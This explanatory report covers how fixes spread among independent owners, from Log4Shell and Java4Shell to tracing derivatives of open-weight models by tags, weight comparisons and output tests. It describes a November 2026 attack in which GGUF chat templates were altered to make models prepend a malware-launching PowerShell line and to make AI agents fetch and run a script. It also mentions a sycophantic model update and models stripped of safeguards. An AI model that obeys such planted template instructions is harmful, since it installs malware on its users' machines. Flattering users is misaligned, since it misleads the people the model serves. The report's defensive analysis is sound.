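# Getting one fix adopted by hundreds of independent owners, from the Year 2000 problem to open-weight AI models

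## Why one fix has to be made by many owners

A patch is a change that removes a fault from a program after its release. Patching is fairly simple when the people who wrote the program also run it. It is harder when thousands of companies, agencies and individuals each run their own copy, because each of them has to make the change and none of them answers to the others. People who work in software security have dealt with this problem for decades. Developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, alter and republish, now face a version of it, and only part of that earlier experience applies.

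### How a flaw travels with a component

Programmers usually build a program largely from components that other people wrote, called its dependencies. Those components have their own dependencies, which are indirect dependencies of the program.

Suppose a web agency built a bicycle shop's online store with Next.js, a popular framework that contains React, a library for building web pages. Developers say that Next.js and the shop's site are downstream of React, and that React is upstream of them. On November 29, 2025, the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported that one crafted web request could make a server using certain React features run an attacker's code. According to React's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), the team had a fix two days later and published it on December 3.

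Publishing the fix did not by itself protect the shop. Six frameworks and build tools, among them Next.js, depended on the flawed packages or included them. Next.js therefore needed its own corrected versions, one for each of seven release lines, and somebody then had to choose the right one, install it and put the site back online. Until then, the shop kept running the old React code. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025) records that working attack code was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, which arguably left the shop worse off than before it. The shop is the owner of its copy here because it controls that copy and can decide whether to change it.

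The software that runs AI models has the same structure. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 published packages for building and running language models and the 28,704 dependency links between them. A critical flaw reached an average of 142 packages at the second layer of dependency and 238 at the third. Transformers, a library for loading and running models, directly or indirectly affects more than 1,300 other packages. These counts cover only two public registries, so they exclude private applications that use the packages.

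### Hosted services, and what "no central authority" means

The bicycle shop's customers had nothing to install, because the service they use runs on the shop's server and one upgrade there protects all of them. The same holds for an AI model that a company runs on its own machines and offers over the internet. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users did not have to find out that they had the faulty version or decide whether to replace it.

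A hosted model also has an operator that a government can contact. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department instructed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on June 30. The government needed only one letter to one company to carry out the order and one decision to reverse it.

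Distributed software has no such addressee. An effort to fix it is "without a central authority" when nobody can order or make the change on every copy. A government can still order changes within its jurisdiction, and a hosting company can act on the machines it runs. When the React flaw became public, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, added firewall rules that shielded every site it hosted, free of charge and without any action by the sites' owners. Yet Vercel's *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* warned customers not to rely on the firewall and told them to upgrade immediately. Vercel could not act on sites on other companies' servers.

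Much of the experience with such efforts comes from four cases. Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a flaw in a Java logging component embedded deep in a vast number of business programs, often without their owners' knowledge. Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, let outsiders read parts of the memory of servers that used the encryption library OpenSSL. The Year 2000 problem arose because many programs stored years as two digits, and organisations around the world had to correct their systems before one fixed date. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP project released fixes on October 21, 2026.

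### Open weights and their derivatives

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware and change it, and the developer cannot recall it. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on the governance of such models, states that after release "they cannot be contained."

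Open-weight models are capable. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. A year later, George Kurtz, who heads the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that they were "getting almost as good as frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

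People rarely leave a popular model as they found it. The model they start from is the base model, and what they make from it is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, quantised or merged them; using the same architecture or code is not enough. Derivatives arise in four main ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, such as legal documents or customer chats, and alters the existing weights.
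- An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay as they were.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them.
- Quantising stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

A derivative can become a base for other models. A company might fine-tune a model, a hobbyist might merge the result with another model, and a third person might quantise the merge for laptops, all without telling the original developer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found bases with very many direct descendants as well as lines of descent many generations long. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün,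 2026) reported that the site held 3.27 million public model repositories by November 26, 2026.

Derivation differs from dependency in how owners can apply a fix, and this affects every later step. The bicycle shop's site keeps React as a separate part with a version number, so its owner can replace the old version with a new one. The owner of a fine-tuned model cannot replace the base weights this way, because further training has altered them. The owner would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model and test the result again. Quantised copies are easier to fix, since their makers can rerun the conversion on the corrected weights. Adapters are somewhere in between, because they remain separate files but were trained to work with the old weights.

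### Where a flaw in a model can sit

How closely a safety fix resembles an ordinary patch depends on whether the flaw is in the file format or the code that loads the model, in the settings and templates that come with the model, or in the behaviour that the weights produce. An attack on Hugging Face users in November 2026 used both the loading stage (the file format or code) and the accompanying settings or templates. The attack was deliberate, but a mistake in either place would spread with copies of the model in the same way.

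The attacker, under the account name Mir2k, published two models in GGUF, a common file format for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that state where each block of weights is. Loading programs read only those blocks, so Mir2k could append a Windows trojan after the last one without affecting the model. Düzgün points out that the rival format Safetensors does not allow this, because its loader rejects any file that the declared weights do not fill exactly. Adding a similar check to GGUF loaders would be an ordinary software patch, as would repairing loading libraries such as transformers. Hu and colleagues note that past flaws in these libraries have let attackers run code remotely. Such patches leave the weights unchanged, and one updated program covers every model its owner runs with it.

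Mir2k also used the chat template, a small program distributed with the model that assembles each conversation into the text the model reads. Mir2k altered it to instruct the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who ran that line would unpack and start the trojan. Düzgün also found three repositories from a second account whose templates were written to make AI agents download and run a script. Repairing a template also leaves the weights unchanged, and Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds a clean file. The work is like correcting a configuration file, except that GGUF stores the template inside the model file, so every copy has to be corrected separately.

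Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one of the files, with the same cryptographic fingerprint, was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. People who had already downloaded a file still had it on their machines. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total, which is an upper limit on the number of people affected.

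Flaws in a model's behaviour are hard to fix because there is no faulty line of code to correct. If a model gives dangerous instructions or produces abusive text because of what it learned in training, the usual remedy is more training, which takes data, computing power and a fresh round of tests. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, observe that developers often issue major versions only once or twice a year, and propose something closer to a patch. Their method trains a prefix, a short string of extra numerical inputs placed before whatever the user writes, to push the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters, which makes it small enough to send out quickly. In their tests, it brought safety gains comparable to those of the safer models it imitated. But each customer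 still has to decide to apply the prefix, and anyone who prefers the old behaviour can leave it off, because the model's weights have not changed.

### Four kinds of owner

Even a good fix stays unused for different reasons, and a measure that works on one owner may be useless for the next.

Some owners do not know that they have the flaw. Next.js carries its own copy of React instead of listing it as a normal dependency, and Davidson warned that many dependency checkers would therefore miss it. After the PHP2Shell announcement, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Better inventories and direct notices help these owners. The owner of a quantised merge may be worse off than any of them if nobody recorded which models went into it.

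Other owners know about the flaw but cannot fix it themselves. The PHP project's fixes reach back only to version 8.2. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. The scan suggests a much lower share, but its figure is a minimum. Owners of finished products may also have to wait for the manufacturer. *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet among the companies that issued their own advisories. Another warning does little for these owners, who need a backport (a fix rewritten for the old version they run) or someone to do the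 work for them. The equivalent for models would be an owner who no longer has the data or the computing budget to repeat a fine-tune.

A third group could act but sees no reason to. The nearest documented example on PHP2Shell comes from PHP's own developers. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of them noticed early signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, other problems had clearer consequences, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, so work stalled and restarted for months. The flaw became the top priority on August 11, 2026, when outside researchers reported a working attack. An owner may well decide the same way when a fix has certain drawbacks now and nobody has seen an attack. Deadlines, liability and evidence of real attacks can change that decision, and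 owners don't have to make it when fixes arrive by default.

Some owners do not want the fix. They are uncommon in ordinary software security, where a flaw usually endangers the owner's own system. But a safety fix to a model's behaviour often protects other people, and it may remove what the owner wanted from the model. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which signal that somebody has removed the safeguards. Some of their makers advertise them for cyberattacks. Others object to the safeguards on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely known removal tool, calls the safeguards "censorship." Notices and easier installation will not persuade these owners. Hubs and laws can make such models harder to obtain, although in October Hugging Face took down one model marketed for offensive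 hacking and left up others by the same uploader.

The same person can belong to different groups for different flaws. All five repositories in the November attack advertised models without safeguards. Someone who downloaded one of them would presumably want the trojan removed but reject an update that trained the model to refuse requests again.

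## Finding every copy of a flawed software component

Owners can't fix a flaw until they know they have it. In December 2021, thousands of organisations were trying at the same time to find out whether they had Log4j, the component with the Log4Shell flaw.

### How a line of text could take over a server

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are running records of events such as logins, searches and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Most business programs keep logs, and Log4j was simple to use, so developers had built it into thousands of other packages.

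The flaw came from a convenience feature. When a log message contained an expression in a certain notation, Log4j replaced the expression with a value looked up elsewhere. In July 2013, a member of the Log4j community submitted code that extended these lookups to the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which Java programs use to fetch data and objects from directory servers. The volunteers accepted the code. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have spotted the danger, but the volunteers had no resources for one. President Biden had ordered that the Board, a panel of US government officials and industry experts, be created to examine major security incidents, and Log4j was its first case.

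An attacker could exploit a website that logs every failed login, including the user name entered. As the user name, the attacker types a lookup expression containing the address of a server they control. The website rejects the login and passes the expression to Log4j, which treats it as an instruction and contacts the attacker's server. The reply points to Java code, which the website's server loads and runs. The attacker needs no password and can put the expression in any text that the website logs, such as a search query. US government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10.

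### From private report to public attacks

On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working example of an attack. The Log4j developers prepared the fix in the open, as they did with all their code, so anyone could see the proposed changes from November 29. They added the fix to the public source code on December 5 and published a release candidate (a near-final version for testing) the next day. Apache did not issue a security warning at that point.

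On December 9, the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a security company, had posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack there. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the release candidate, but could not confirm this. Reports of real attacks soon appeared on Twitter. Apache published the corrected version, 2.15.0, earlier than planned, on December 10.

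One technology company saw a spike in attackers scanning for vulnerable systems less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

Version 2.15.0 was only the first of four fixes. The publicity led researchers to look harder at Log4j, and they found more flaws. One, published on December 14, again let attackers run code, and Apache fixed it in version 2.16.0. Version 2.17.0 fixed a flaw, published on December 18, that could crash a program. Version 2.17.1 fixed another, published on December 28, that an attacker could exploit by changing Log4j's configuration file. An owner who had upgraded on December 10 had three more upgrades to consider before the end of the month. The old Log4j 1.2 had a related flaw, and its owners had to move to version 2 to remove it.

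### Why the fix moved slowly through other packages

Many owners could not simply install the new Log4j, because they had never installed the old one. It had come in through something else. Suppose that a warehouse company runs a stock-control program. The program's vendor built it with a reporting toolkit, the toolkit uses a search library, and the search library uses Log4j. The fix then has to pass through four sets of people:

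1. The Log4j volunteers release a corrected version.
2. The search library's maintainers change the version of Log4j that their library asks for, test the library and release it.
3. The toolkit's maintainers do the same with the new search library.
4. The vendor rebuilds the stock-control program with the new toolkit and sends out an update, which the warehouse company installs.

If each of the last three steps takes a week, the warehouse company stays exposed for three weeks after Log4j releases its fix. If the search library's only maintainer has lost interest, the company may wait indefinitely. Every further fix has to go through the same steps. Log4j 2.16.0 came out only days after 2.15.0, quite possibly before the first fix had got past the second step.

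As a shortcut, the vendor can list the corrected Log4j directly in the stock-control program, and Java's build tools will choose it over the old one. Google (2021) explained that Java developers usually name one exact version of each component they need, but the tools use that version only if no other version of the same component appears earlier in the chain. The vendor still has to know that the program contains Log4j, and has to check that the search library works with a version the library's maintainers may never have tried.

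JavaScript developers who use npm, the language's main package registry, often specify a range of versions instead. The next time they build their program, the tools select the newest version in the range, with any fix it contains. Fixes spread much faster this way, although new faults can spread with them.

Google's researchers measured how far Log4j had spread through Maven Central, the largest public repository of Java packages. On December 16, 2021, they counted 35,863 packages with at least one version that depended on the affected code, more than 8% of the repository. The average published flaw affected 2%, and the median was below 0.1%. Only about 7,000 of the packages used Log4j directly. In most packages, it first appeared five levels down the chain of dependencies, and in some as many as nine.

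The count later fell by about half. The public record of the flaw had first named two parts of Log4j, but a clarification established that only one, log4j-core, was vulnerable. On that basis, Google counted just over 17,000 packages on December 19, or roughly 4% of the repository. The figures on depth come from the earlier, larger count. An overly broad description of a flaw can misdirect a search from the start, and some maintainers presumably spent part of that first week looking for a component that was not vulnerable.

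The survey indicates how much work the maintainers faced, but neither figure measures how many owners were exposed. One package may be in thousands of running programs or in none, and the survey left out software that companies distribute directly to customers. Within a week, maintainers had released corrected versions of 4,620 packages, about 13% of the original total, which Google called a massive effort. For earlier critical flaws in Java packages, however, fewer than half of the affected packages had ever been fixed, and Google expected the full clean-up to take years. It published a list of 500 affected packages that many others relied on, so that volunteers could start with the fixes that would unblock the most people downstream.

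### How organisations coped

The Cyber Safety Review Board gathered information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals in the first half of 2022. It found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. They also had the technical staff and established procedures to judge the risk and prompt the rest of the organisation to act. Israel's national cyber agency, for example, combined vulnerability scan results with a detailed database of systems and data from internet providers, and it assigned dedicated staff to critical infrastructure. Most security frameworks already recommended such practices, but few organisations could follow them quickly enough.

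The rest had to search manually, using scanning tools and custom scripts. Apache could not tell them where to look, because open-source maintainers generally do not know who uses their code. Scanners often missed Log4j when it was packed inside another component. Owners of commercial products depended on the vendors to check for Log4j and supply updates. To save owners some of this work, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened a public list of vulnerable products on December 13 so that they could look up what they had bought. Outside researchers and vendors contributed to the list.

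One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours, roughly what 16 people work in a year, on protecting its own networks from a single flaw. Such work often continued for weeks or months and delayed other tasks, including fixing other flaws. The Board also worried that exhausted security staff would leave the profession.

Part of the effort went into deciding whose advice to follow. Many people first heard about the flaw on social media, especially Twitter, which several of them found valuable. Within days they were also receiving notices from Apache, their vendors, the press and several governments. Later guidance replaced some of the early workarounds with steps that took more work. Successive Log4j releases added to the confusion, since owners had to establish which version was now the right one. Severity scores were of limited help because they do not reflect what a particular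 system does or whether outsiders can reach it. Owners' own alarms also became hard to interpret, because security researchers and criminals were both scanning the internet for vulnerable systems and many organisations could not tell them apart.

Owners who could not upgrade at once could delete the file in Log4j that performed the JNDI lookups, stop their servers from connecting to unknown outside addresses, or take a system off the network. They still had to know where Log4j was to do any of these.

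The Board concluded that Log4j had become an "endemic vulnerability" and that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Google's figures on past flaws make this plausible, and downloads of vulnerable versions continued for years afterwards.

### Why the damage looked smaller than expected

By July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it had expected to find serious harm. Attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. But security companies told the Board about ransomware cases between January and March 2022, and others had seen state-backed groups and criminals exploit the flaw.

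One possible explanation is that the defenders succeeded. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) credits prompt action by security professionals with averting major incidents. This explanation fits the scale of the response. One executive told the Board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend."

The other explanation is that nobody could see the damage. The Board found no authoritative source on how often attacks had succeeded. Many organisations did not record whether an intruder had used Log4j, and most victims had no duty to report attacks. An intruder who got in during December 2021 and stayed quiet would not have appeared in any statistics the following summer. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence does not show how much each contributed. Log4Shell therefore does not prove that a late and incomplete clean-up does little harm.

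### Software bills of materials

Much of the 2021 search went into compiling lists that could have existed beforehand. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Each entry typically gives a component's name, supplier, version and place in the chain of dependencies. In the warehouse example, the vendor would have delivered an SBOM with the stock-control program, and the company would have stored it with the SBOMs for everything else it runs. On December 10, staff could have searched them all for Log4j and had an answer within minutes. Lineage records could similarly help people find derivatives of AI models.

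An SBOM would have shortened only the search for the flawed component. The company would still have had to wait for fixed versions of the search library, the toolkit and the vendor's product, but it would have known immediately which machines to protect in the meantime and which supplier to call.

The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them. The Board attributed this partly to inconsistent field descriptions, which made the lists hard to process automatically, and partly to missing version information, without which an owner cannot tell whether a listed copy of Log4j is vulnerable.

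A list can also be too shallow. In Google's original count, fewer than one in five affected packages used Log4j directly, so a list of only direct dependencies would have missed it in the rest. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, allows the same gap. It requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, but the SBOM needs to cover only top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer could comply and still omit a library five levels down.

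Other lists are out of date, because the vendor changed a component in an update without regenerating the SBOM, or because an administrator later installed a plug-in. Products whose makers have gone out of business may never get an SBOM. In August 2025, CISA published a draft of new minimum contents for SBOMs that addresses some of these problems. The draft adds a cryptographic hash, which lets an owner identify an exact file, and a statement of whether the list describes the software before, during or after its build. These additions should make existing lists more reliable, but they don't help an owner whose supplier sends no list.

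### The hunt for Java in November 2026

On November 17, 2026, organisations had to search again, this time for Java itself, when the security company Calif published a flaw it named Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938 in the public catalogue of software flaws). The faulty code is in OpenJDK, the free version of the Java runtime, which runs programs written in Java. This code decodes Base64, a common way of representing binary data as text. On certain processors, it uses special instructions to do this faster, and a malformed input can then make it write beyond the memory reserved for the result. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that this usually crashes the program, but that an attacker who carefully arranges the neighbouring memory can take control of the server. *Java4Shell* (Calif, 2026) lists widely used products in which the company's researchers took control without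 an account, including the login system Keycloak and the project-tracking tool Jira.

Owners started from a better position than in 2021. Oracle, the company that leads Java's development, released corrected versions on the day of the announcement, and Calif held back the attack details for individual products. A fix to the runtime also takes fewer steps to reach programs than a fix to Log4j. If an owner has installed Java separately on a server, one update protects every program that uses it, and the owner doesn't have to wait for a chain of maintainers to act first.

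Many products, however, come with their own copy of Java, and their owners faced the same problem as five years earlier. *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA told organisations to search their software inventories for affected Java installations, including those bundled with other companies' applications. The copies also go by different names. *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* (Condon, 2026) lists ten affected distributions, including those from Amazon, Microsoft, SAP and Red Hat. Two days after the announcement, Cisco, Elastic, Red Hat and Siemens were detailing the effects on their own products, according to *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026). Customers of other vendors had to wait for a similar statement or check for themselves.

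Unlike Log4Shell, Java4Shell depends on the processor. The faulty code runs only on processors with a particular set of instructions, which recent Intel server chips and recent AMD chips have and ARM chips do not. Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) notes that the same program file can therefore be safe on one machine and exploitable on another. An SBOM for the application may leave out the runtime if the owner installs it separately. An SBOM for a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, should include the runtime, but it cannot show which processor the image will run on. A company that moves the image from an ARM server to a new Intel one could become vulnerable without changing any software. For this reason, Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) follows the flaw from the container image to the running host and looks at where scanners stop along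 the way. Owners need a list of components, an inventory of machines, and a way to connect the two.

Companies disagreed about how urgent the search was. Calif rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10 under the newest scoring system, while Oracle gave it 8.1. Condon, whose company reproduced the flaw, thought the publicity exaggerated the danger. An attacker who had found a way to reach the decoder could crash a vulnerable program with just a burst of requests, but taking it over required a second weakness that reveals the layout of the program's memory, and different steps for each product. Early reports give Condon's view some support. By November 19, security companies had seen attempted attacks but had confirmed no successful ones. That was only two days after the announcement, so the reports are weak evidence of what attackers might achieve later.

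In the meantime, owners could start Java with an option that turns off the fast decoder. This stopped the memory error in Condon's tests on three of the affected versions. Like deleting the lookup file from Log4j, the workaround helps only with copies the owner has found. It also requires control over how the program starts, which the buyer of a sealed appliance may not have.

Such searches are likely to become more frequent. Calif's researcher found the flaw in about an hour with the help of an AI coding tool and had a working attack two hours later, spending less than $200 on computing in total. The same company had disclosed PHP2Shell a month before. Oracle's November update covered 652 flaws across its products. Few of them will set off a worldwide search, but each leaves some owners unsure whether they have the affected version. The Board warned in 2022 that security staff could not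 keep devoting most of their resources to reacting to new vulnerabilities. An organisation that still compiles its inventory by hand after each announcement will probably fall further behind.

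## Finding every model derived from a flawed one

The developer of a flawed base model has less information to search with than an owner looking for Java in November 2026, who had version numbers. A fine-tuned model is a new set of weights under a new name, and its maker may not have recorded which model it came from.

### What makers declare about their models

On Hugging Face, the maker of a derivative can name its parent in the `base_model` field at the top of the model card (the page that describes the model). Hugging Face turns the entry into a tag that links the derivative to its parent and shows the type of derivation, such as fine-tuning or quantising. To list a model's derivatives, a developer searches for every model tagged with its name, then repeats the search for each result until nothing new appears.

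*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used these tags to draw family trees, including one for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 146 declared derivatives at the time. If IBM had then found a flaw in Granite, its first search would have returned 18 models: 13 quantised copies and five fine-tunes. The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes. If the makers of those two had left the field blank, IBM would have found only 16 models and missed 130.

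Most makers do not name the parent model. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent for only 25.8%. Base models have no parent, but they account for little of the missing information because the researchers estimate that they make up less than 1% of models on the site. Parent information was missing for 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth of models and more than 88% of rarely downloaded ones.

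Some of the entries are also wrong. Makers often copy a card from another repository, including the name of the parent model, or edit the fields so that they no longer show the model's true line of descent. A wrong entry can hide a derivative of the flawed model, or lead the developer to warn somebody whose model is unaffected.

A developer can fill some of the gaps using the configuration file that comes with many models. This file may name the model from which training started. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined it with the tag and found a possible parent for 93.46% of the language models in its dataset. These results were raw text that still needed checking, so the share of correct parents was presumably lower.

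The description on the card can help too. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that collected every model name from a card's text, excluding the `base_model` field. The program found the right parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derivatives. All of them had a known parent, however, and the program would probably do worse on models whose makers documented little.

### Family sizes and downloads

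Most declared families are broad and shallow. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. About one in five of these fine-tunes had a declared grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent, although a few lines of descent ran to nearly 40 generations. A search two or three steps deep would therefore find most of the declared descendants. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

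The true families are probably larger and deeper. Tracing each additional generation requires another correct tag, and a derivative's model card is on average only about half as long as its parent's. Published rankings of the most popular base models have the same weakness, because studies such as *The ATOM Report* (2026) take their counts of derivatives from Hugging Face's data.

A small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. According to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), Hugging Face's analysis of January to August 2026 covered 2.96 million public model repositories, and 1.5% of them, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In an earlier report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 49.6% of downloads to 200 models.

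Download counts are a poor measure of exposure. A company may download a model once and offer it to a million customers, and an attacker needs only one copy. A developer with limited time therefore shouldn't rely on downloads alone to decide which derivatives to start with.

### Comparing weights

When nobody has declared a model's parent, the weights may reveal it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models started from separate random weights.

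The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. These are small calculating elements, thousands to a layer, each with its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, and anyone can shuffle them consistently without changing the model's answers. Two models that started from separate random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves the units in the same positions.

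To compare a suspect model with the flawed one, the researchers do the following:

1. They take the same layer from both models and calculate how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. They pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. They check whether the paired units are in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)). Here *h* is the number of units, and *d* is the difference between the positions of two paired units.
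4. They convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models were independent. They then repeat the procedure for the other layers and combine the p-values into one.

In a layer with only five units, if each unit pairs with the one in the same position, every *d* is 0 and *r* is 1. If units 1 to 5 pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and *r* is −0.3. Five units are too few to prove much, but a close match across thousands of units in dozens of layers is practically impossible by chance.

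Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, whose makers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third as many as Meta had used to train it originally. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

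If the developer's own model meets certain assumptions about its training, the p-values are exact, so the developer can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. With a threshold of one in a billion, a scan of three million unrelated models would most likely produce no false alarms. The test would still have easily flagged the related pairs in the trial.

Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a sturdier version that uses two sets of weights in each layer. The units must be in the same order in both sets for the layer to work. The test pairs one model's units with the other's, separately for each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The test also works on models with different architectures, and it still detected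 the relationship after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models, but nobody has proved that they always will.

Scanning the whole hub would be a large job because it would mean reading the weights of every candidate. Hugging Face's models and datasets together took up more than 76 petabytes by the end of 2025. Lan and colleagues designed a compact fingerprint for predicting how similar two blocks of weights are without reading them in full. They built it to save storage space, but a hub could presumably use something similar to shortlist models for the full test.

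### Comparing outputs

When a company lets customers use a model over the internet but keeps its weights private, outsiders can only send it text and read the replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. It uses the observation that a derivative usually matches its parent's continuation of a text more often than an unrelated model does.

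1. The tester chooses control models, which do similar work to the flawed model but are not ancestors of the suspect.
2. The tester writes random short prompts and leaves out any with an obvious continuation, such as the start of a famous quotation.
3. Every model receives the same prompts, and the tester records the first token of each reply.
4. The tester counts how often the suspect's token matches the flawed model's, and how often it matches each control's.
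5. A statistical test establishes whether the suspect agrees with the flawed model significantly more often than with every control. A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the risk of a chance finding at 5% or less.

If the suspect model matched the flawed model on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 600, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Chance could easily explain a difference between 30 and 26 matches on 100 prompts.

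The researchers tested the method on two collections with more than 600 models in total. In the main trials, the test picked each model's parent from all the candidates. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of its picks were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the derivatives (recall). When the researchers specified one suspected parent, as the developer of a flawed model would, precision was close to 100% and recall stayed about the same.

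Even so, if a base model had 1,000 derivatives, the test would miss 100 to 200 of them. False alarms could also be more common on a real hub. Most of the models in the trials were derivatives of something, whereas the descendants of any one base model are a tiny fraction of the models on Hugging Face. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of its 2.96 million models, the developer would have nearly 3,000 false leads.

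On the more varied collection, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test also picks up weaker resemblances unrelated to descent, such as those between models with similar training data. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on this collection fell below 10%, because a coding model, for example, needs other coding models as controls.

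The developer of the flawed model may also be able to identify derived models from their output. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests for this with exact p-values, but the tester needs the original model's training data. Developers are often unwilling to publish this data, though they can run the tests themselves. The tests also require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

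### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. In one method that Zhu and colleagues describe, the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string and later prompts a suspect model with the beginning of that string. If the suspect model completes the string, it almost certainly descends from the original. The test needs no access to the weights and takes far fewer prompts than a statistical comparison.

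A fingerprint can't help trace models already public without one. Further training can also weaken planted signals, and Nikolić and colleagues note that watermarks in particular often hold up poorly when people customise a model. Watermarks that a program adds while the model produces text are no use for open weights, because owners run the model with their own software and can leave that program out.

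### Merged, distilled and private models

Merging complicates every method. A maker may list only one of several parents. If the maker assembled the model from whole layers of others, the weight-based test can identify the borrowed parts, as when Zhu and colleagues found components of the French company Mistral's 7B model inside StripedHyena, a model with a different design. Averaging is probably harder to untangle because it mixes every weight. If all the parents came from the same base model, the test should still link the merge to that base. But it doesn't distinguish a parent from a sibling, so it would not show which fine-tunes went into the merge, which matters if the flaw came from one of them. An output-based test requires one candidate to be clearly the closest, so it may fail when a merge resembles two candidates about equally.

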